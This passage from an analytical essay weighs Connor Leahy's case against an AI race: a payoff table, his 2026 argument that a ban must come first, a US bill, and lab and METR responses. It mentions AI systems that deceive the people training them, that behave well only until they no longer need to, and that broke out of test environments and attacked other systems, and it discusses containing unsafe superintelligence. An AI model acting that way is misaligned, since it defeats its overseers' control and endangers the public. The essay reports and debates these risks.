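That conclusion depends on how likely the builder is to keep control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country scores 100 if it builds superintelligence first and controls it, 60 if nobody builds it, 20 if a rival builds and controls it, and 0 if the builder loses control. If both countries race, each is equally likely to finish first, and rushing makes control harder.

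| Builder's chance of keeping control | Neither builds | Only your country builds | Only the rival builds | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% alone, 30% in a race | 60 | 50 | 10 | 18 |
| 80% alone, 60% in a race | 60 | 80 | 16 | 36 |

Leahy describes a case in which there is no chance of controlling AGI. A country would then gain nothing by racing, so a government that understood this would stop without needing to trust anybody. Tegmark drew this hopeful conclusion in a speech covered by Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI* (2024). He thought the US and China would both impose safety standards, since whoever got AGI first would lose control of it. Alfour similarly told the Canadian committee that every country would benefit from halting its own superintelligence programmes.

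With a 50% chance of control, a country does best to hold back if its rival holds back, and to race if its rival races. An agreement to hold back could last if each side could check that the other was keeping to it. With an 80% chance, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so they end up with payoffs of 36 each when they could have had 60 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement would need penalties to last.

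Leahy put the chance near zero because, he said, developers grow AI systems from data and don't understand the result. He compared such a system to a company's huge, tangled program whose bugs nobody can find, except that an AI keeps getting more powerful as it gets more tangled. User feedback may produce a decent chatbot, he said, but a system that runs governments and armies would need to be far more reliable, and a clever system can learn to deceive the people who give it feedback.

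These are good reasons to expect a rushed effort to fail, but they don't show that control is impossible, and *The Compendium* doesn't quite say so either. Its summary says that coexisting with such powerful AI would take breakthroughs worthy of a Nobel Prize and billions or trillions of dollars, and that its authors "suspect" there isn't enough time. Leahy told Docker that developers could solve alignment step by step if they shut everything down after each new model until they understood every part of it. He thought this would work but wasn't realistic.

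Supporters of a lead argue that a country two years ahead could spend one of those years on safety, while a country two weeks ahead could not. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for an American lead in 2024. *Summary of Situational Awareness* gives his view that aligning superhuman systems is difficult "but probably doable", given a lot of resources, and that a Chinese victory might bring permanent totalitarian rule. Leahy told Docker that Aschenbrenner's whole argument about alignment was a sentence about muddling through. This was unfair, since Aschenbrenner gave the problem a chapter, but Leahy was right that the case for racing depends on a solution nobody has found yet.

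A lead may also be worth less than it seems. Aschenbrenner warned that American safety work would be mostly irrelevant if other countries stole the finished model. Leahy expects superintelligence within about six months of AGI, so even a leader determined to use its head start would have little time. The leader would also have to know when to stop, and the Canadian committee heard that developers may not recognise the first superintelligent system until it is too late. If Tegmark is right that a sprint by one side provokes the other, the leader will be under pressure to use its head start to go faster.

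Leahy also argues against seeking a lead by comparing it to Ronald Reagan's plan for a space-based defense against nuclear missiles. A nearly finished shield would have given the Soviet Union a reason to strike before it was complete. Similarly, if China thought that America was about to build AGI and use it to destroy the Chinese state, it might strike first. Unlike the suicide argument, this one doesn't depend on the winner losing control. It is stronger if China expects the Americans to keep control, so it still has force against someone as optimistic as Aschenbrenner.

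Anthony Aguirre, who works with Tegmark at the Future of Life Institute, sees the same flaw in racing as Leahy. In *Keep the Future Human* he objects to the assumption that the state that develops AGI will be able to control it. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and a co-author make the more modest argument that racing isn't in the self-interest of the major developers, and powerful states in particular. They think supporters of racing underestimate the risks, overestimate what the winner would gain, and neglect the alternatives. Because these are matters of degree, the argument can still persuade a reader who thinks the winner has a fair chance of controlling AGI. In the table's 80% case, for example, lowering the prize from 100 to 70 would make building alone worth 56, less than the 60 for holding back.

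But even then a country would do better to race if it expected its rival to race. An MP on the Canadian committee asked what would happen if Russia or China stayed outside a treaty. Leahy and Alfour's side replied that nobody can win once superintelligence exists, but that until then there is "an actual race", in which countries gain a lot from stronger systems they can still steer. This is a significant concession, because it means a government has good reason to keep going up to a point that the witnesses themselves say it may not recognise.

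## 2026: the call for a ban, and the companies' replies

Leahy had argued against racing on the grounds that whoever builds superintelligence will lose control of it. In 2026, around the time he moved to ControlAI, he published an argument aimed at people who reject that claim. He argues that even if they had found a way to control a superintelligence, they would still need a worldwide ban before they could responsibly begin building one.

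### Why a safe project would need a ban first

The argument has five steps.

1. Suppose a team has a research plan that would, if the team carried it out, produce a superintelligence it can control.
2. To carry out the plan, the team must learn a great deal about intelligence and how to build it.
3. An uncontrolled superintelligence takes less knowledge than a controlled one, and lies on the same technical path.
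4. So the team will know how to build the uncontrolled kind before it can build the controlled kind. It might then build one by accident, or somebody might leave with the knowledge or read it in the team's papers.
5. To prevent this, the team needs absolute secrecy and control, or a method that teaches nobody anything useful for the uncontrolled kind, or a global ban with powerful enforcement.

Leahy concludes that the ban has to come first. He calls any unilateral attempt to build superintelligence an open threat to conquer the world by force, because the builder would impose its preferred future on everyone else. His allies Miotti and Wasil propose a single international consortium for the same reason.

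The fourth step is the most convincing, and Leahy's career illustrates it. EleutherAI's founders didn't plan to help launch Stability AI, but their recruits and know-how went there. The fifth step is weaker, because the list leaves out the possibility of a temporary lead. A team far enough ahead might finish the controlled version before anyone else could use what had leaked. Leahy can answer that the team wouldn't know how far ahead it needed to be.

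One commenter described a ban as time to write a textbook. Given long enough, the commenter argued, researchers could make safe superintelligence almost as easy to build as the unsafe kind, which would reduce the danger in step 4. Another replied that nobody can tell how large the gap in difficulty is, so every team will be tempted to deploy too early. That supports Leahy's case against the companies, but the same uncertainty would make his ban harder to end, because governments would also struggle to tell when the gap had closed.

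The simplest objection was that nobody can build a useful superintelligence without solving control along the way. The commenter cited the step from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, much as OpenAI had in 2023, and argued that Anthropic builds the strongest models because it is obsessed with controlling them. If so, step 3 is wrong, because developers make progress on safety and capability together. The history is accurate, but it concerns systems that people could correct after they misbehaved. It doesn't show that a company would notice the difference between a superintelligence that shares its aims and one that behaves well only until it no longer has to.

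The objection that deserves the most attention came from a commenter who works at a frontier lab, who argued that the world can survive an unsafe superintelligence as long as safe ones have far more computing power. In this view, the safe systems would have to use some of that power for defence, but a leaked or misaligned system with few chips couldn't beat them.

Other readers answered that this assumes the safe systems already exist. According to step 4, unsafe systems become possible first, and one might be running on the lab's own servers with all the lab's computing power. One reader argued that a late defence could succeed only if the unsafe system took a long time to become dominant and couldn't sabotage its rivals in the meantime. People would have to build a safe system in that period, under pressure, and it would have to be stronger than the unsafe one, or at least strong enough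 to force a bargain. Some attacks also need little computing power, such as one in which a weak system might only have to help one person obtain and release smallpox.

The lab employee replied that the company monitors the models it uses internally and works with outside parties, but declined to debate an outside expert who didn't know the details of its setup. That is reasonable for an employee to say, but it leaves outsiders dependent on what the company publishes. The containment argument weakens Leahy's claim that a single leak is fatal, but it is a much weaker defense of a company trying to build the first superintelligence, which is the case he cares about.

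### A bill in Congress

ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* presents such a ban as the way to prevent human extinction. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed an American version. According to the Associated Press' *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), the proposal would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying such systems, and some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

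The bill's definition covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The first half is vague, because current models already beat people at many kinds of work but not others. The second half is closer to what Leahy fears, but somebody would have to test for it, and the testers would face the same difficulty as the people who wrote the scaling policies.

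Several employees of the companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. But the Associated Press considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had explained the administration's objection earlier that month, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

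Leahy's argument partly answers Bessent, since a Chinese superintelligence would be no safer for China. By the same argument, the bill wouldn't be enough, because Leahy's fifth step requires a worldwide ban and an American law can't stop a project abroad.

### What people at the companies said

By the summer of 2026 many people inside the companies also wanted to go more slowly, and they signed a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the list from 28 July has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026). Anthropic employed 533, OpenAI 330 and Google 191. They included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. Rohin Shah, who debated Leahy in 2022, also signed, as did Evan Hubinger and Leo Gao, the EleutherAI co-founder who now works at OpenAI.

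In September Jacob Coxon, another signatory, left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to have one.

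In 2023 Leahy and Alfour had complained that safety researchers privately put the risk above 10% but wouldn't say so publicly. That complaint doesn't apply to Hubinger, who now said it under his own name while working for the company concerned. But his admission makes a different problem worse, because three years earlier he had defended scaling policies by arguing that they would stop a company from building models capable of a takeover until it could check whether they would attempt one. He now said there was still no known way to align a superintelligence, and his company had given up its promise to stop unilaterally.

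Amodei replied more hopefully in September with his own call to slow down, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He proposed three steps: companies would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and those countries would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

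Amodei also explained why he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when Leahy signed the letter asking for one. He said the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, and compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He described current models as an "almost endless gold mine" of insight, and thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

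This is a good reply to the 2023 letter, but it weakens the frontier argument. If safety researchers have years of work to do on current models, the need to study strong models is no longer a reason to build stronger ones soon. Amodei has to rely more on his other reasons, which are the benefits of AI, the danger that authoritarian states will build stronger models first, and a leading company's influence on the rest.

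Amodei had defended that influence in October, in an answer to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin. He argued that the race to the top works far better from the frontier, and listed safety choices that had been costly for Anthropic. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described how this race is supposed to work. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He wrote that after a few candidates have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

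The mechanism is plausible, since the companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. But the evidence for it is Amodei's own recollection, and he didn't say how often rivals went on to adopt the practice. He admitted the main drawback, which is that leading makes Anthropic better able to push other companies to improve, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote he added that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. This implies that Anthropic could give up some of its position and keep some of its influence, but he didn't estimate how much of each.

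Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", although he said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. He wanted laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI may improve itself, and control the pace of frontier development. In 2024, Leahy had said that somebody in Amodei's place should ask the government to stop every company. Amodei was now asking it to slow every company down, which went well beyond his own position in 2024. Their remaining disagreement is largely about who decides whether AI can be developed safely. Amodei leaves that judgment to Anthropic, while Leahy would forbid the attempt until somebody proves it can be done safely.

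### The record on Leahy's side

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally, which The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) described as a pledge to halt development if the company failed to control its models' risks. The frontier argument can be used to defend the change, but it was also available in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and its supporters offered it as a better alternative to the pause Leahy wanted. Leahy's allies had called voluntary policies insufficient, and they were right about the most important provision.

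The second piece of evidence comes from METR, which had helped invent scaling policies. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, whose answers a program or another model can grade.

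The measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

| Way of estimating the speed-up | Result |
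|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the result may not carry over to messier real-world work. Readers also can't check much of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said this evidence could speed up other developers. Leahy made secrecy the default at Conjecture on similar grounds, so he is poorly placed to object to that reason, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position.

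The acceleration doesn't prove that Amodei was insincere, since he had said in September that progress was speeding up, including at Anthropic, and the company had invited METR in. It is more damaging for Anthropic that METR concluded the company's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Outsiders who relied on the report would have thought they had more time than they did.

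METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's current scaling policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company reaches it when capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its filing to sell shares, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this test. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, thought in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already met it.

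METR's range is so wide that either reading is defensible. This is a weakness in a safety rule, because the company chooses the reading when it has the most to lose by slowing down.

In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman said he supported independent evaluators with employee-like access. That same month, Axios reported that the New York legislator Alex Bores had criticised the company for trying to block or weaken compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. A company can consistently support voluntary audits and oppose compulsory ones, and Leahy says these companies take the same approach to regulation.

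### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, using its safety reputation to court investors and employees, and quietly weakening its pledges. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The share sale raised more than $81 billion, a record for any company.

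Max Tegmark and Nate Soares signed the text. Leahy isn't among the names at the top of the list, though he may have signed further down. Its charge is close to one Leahy made in 2023, when he said companies were using scaling policies to "safety-wash" their work. But the signatories don't ask for a ban, and they include Guillaume Verdon, who as "Beff Jezos" is one of the best-known advocates of accelerating AI. People who think Anthropic is reckless can endorse the text, and so can people who think its warnings are a way to get rivals regulated. The text is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's reputation had suffered, but not that people supported Leahy's call for a ban.

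### What the companies gave up

The best evidence against Leahy is that both companies held back some of their work in 2026. That summer, AI models broke out of test environments and attacked other systems, which alarmed people on every side of the dispute. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after one of these incidents. Leahy drew a different lesson from them. In an August interview, summarised by Ashby (2026) in *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming*, he said superintelligence "is not a weapon or tool - it's an adversary" and should be illegal everywhere.

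According to Reuters, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, after planning to release it in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The decision shows that OpenAI considers more than speed when it releases a model. It shows less about the company's willingness to slow the race, because the model was already finished and OpenAI had a stronger successor on sale in November.

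Anthropic's delay is a better test, because it came before training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. It therefore delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

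Anthropic had done roughly what its old policy would have required, nine months after it dropped that commitment. This counts against the view that competition makes any unilateral restraint impossible. But much now depends on the company's discretion, since Anthropic chose both the standard and the length of the delay.

The delay is small compared with the acceleration. If Anthropic is making two years of progress in one, as METR's main estimate implies, stopping all research for six weeks would still leave it with nearly 1.8 years' worth of progress that year. Anthropic postponed only one stage of one model.

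Amodei announced a second restriction at the same time. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found this so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He had earlier compared Amodei's proposals to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thought slowing to 85 would have been more accurate. He supposed, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the critical point, in which case the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

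Amodei called it a first small step. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, as Parekh (2026) relayed from Reuters in *AI*. Over six generations, that would add one to one and a half years, about as much extra time as he had said could greatly reduce the risk. The difference between the two figures suggests how much Anthropic thinks it can do alone. Investors didn't seem to mind the smaller figure, since the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement.
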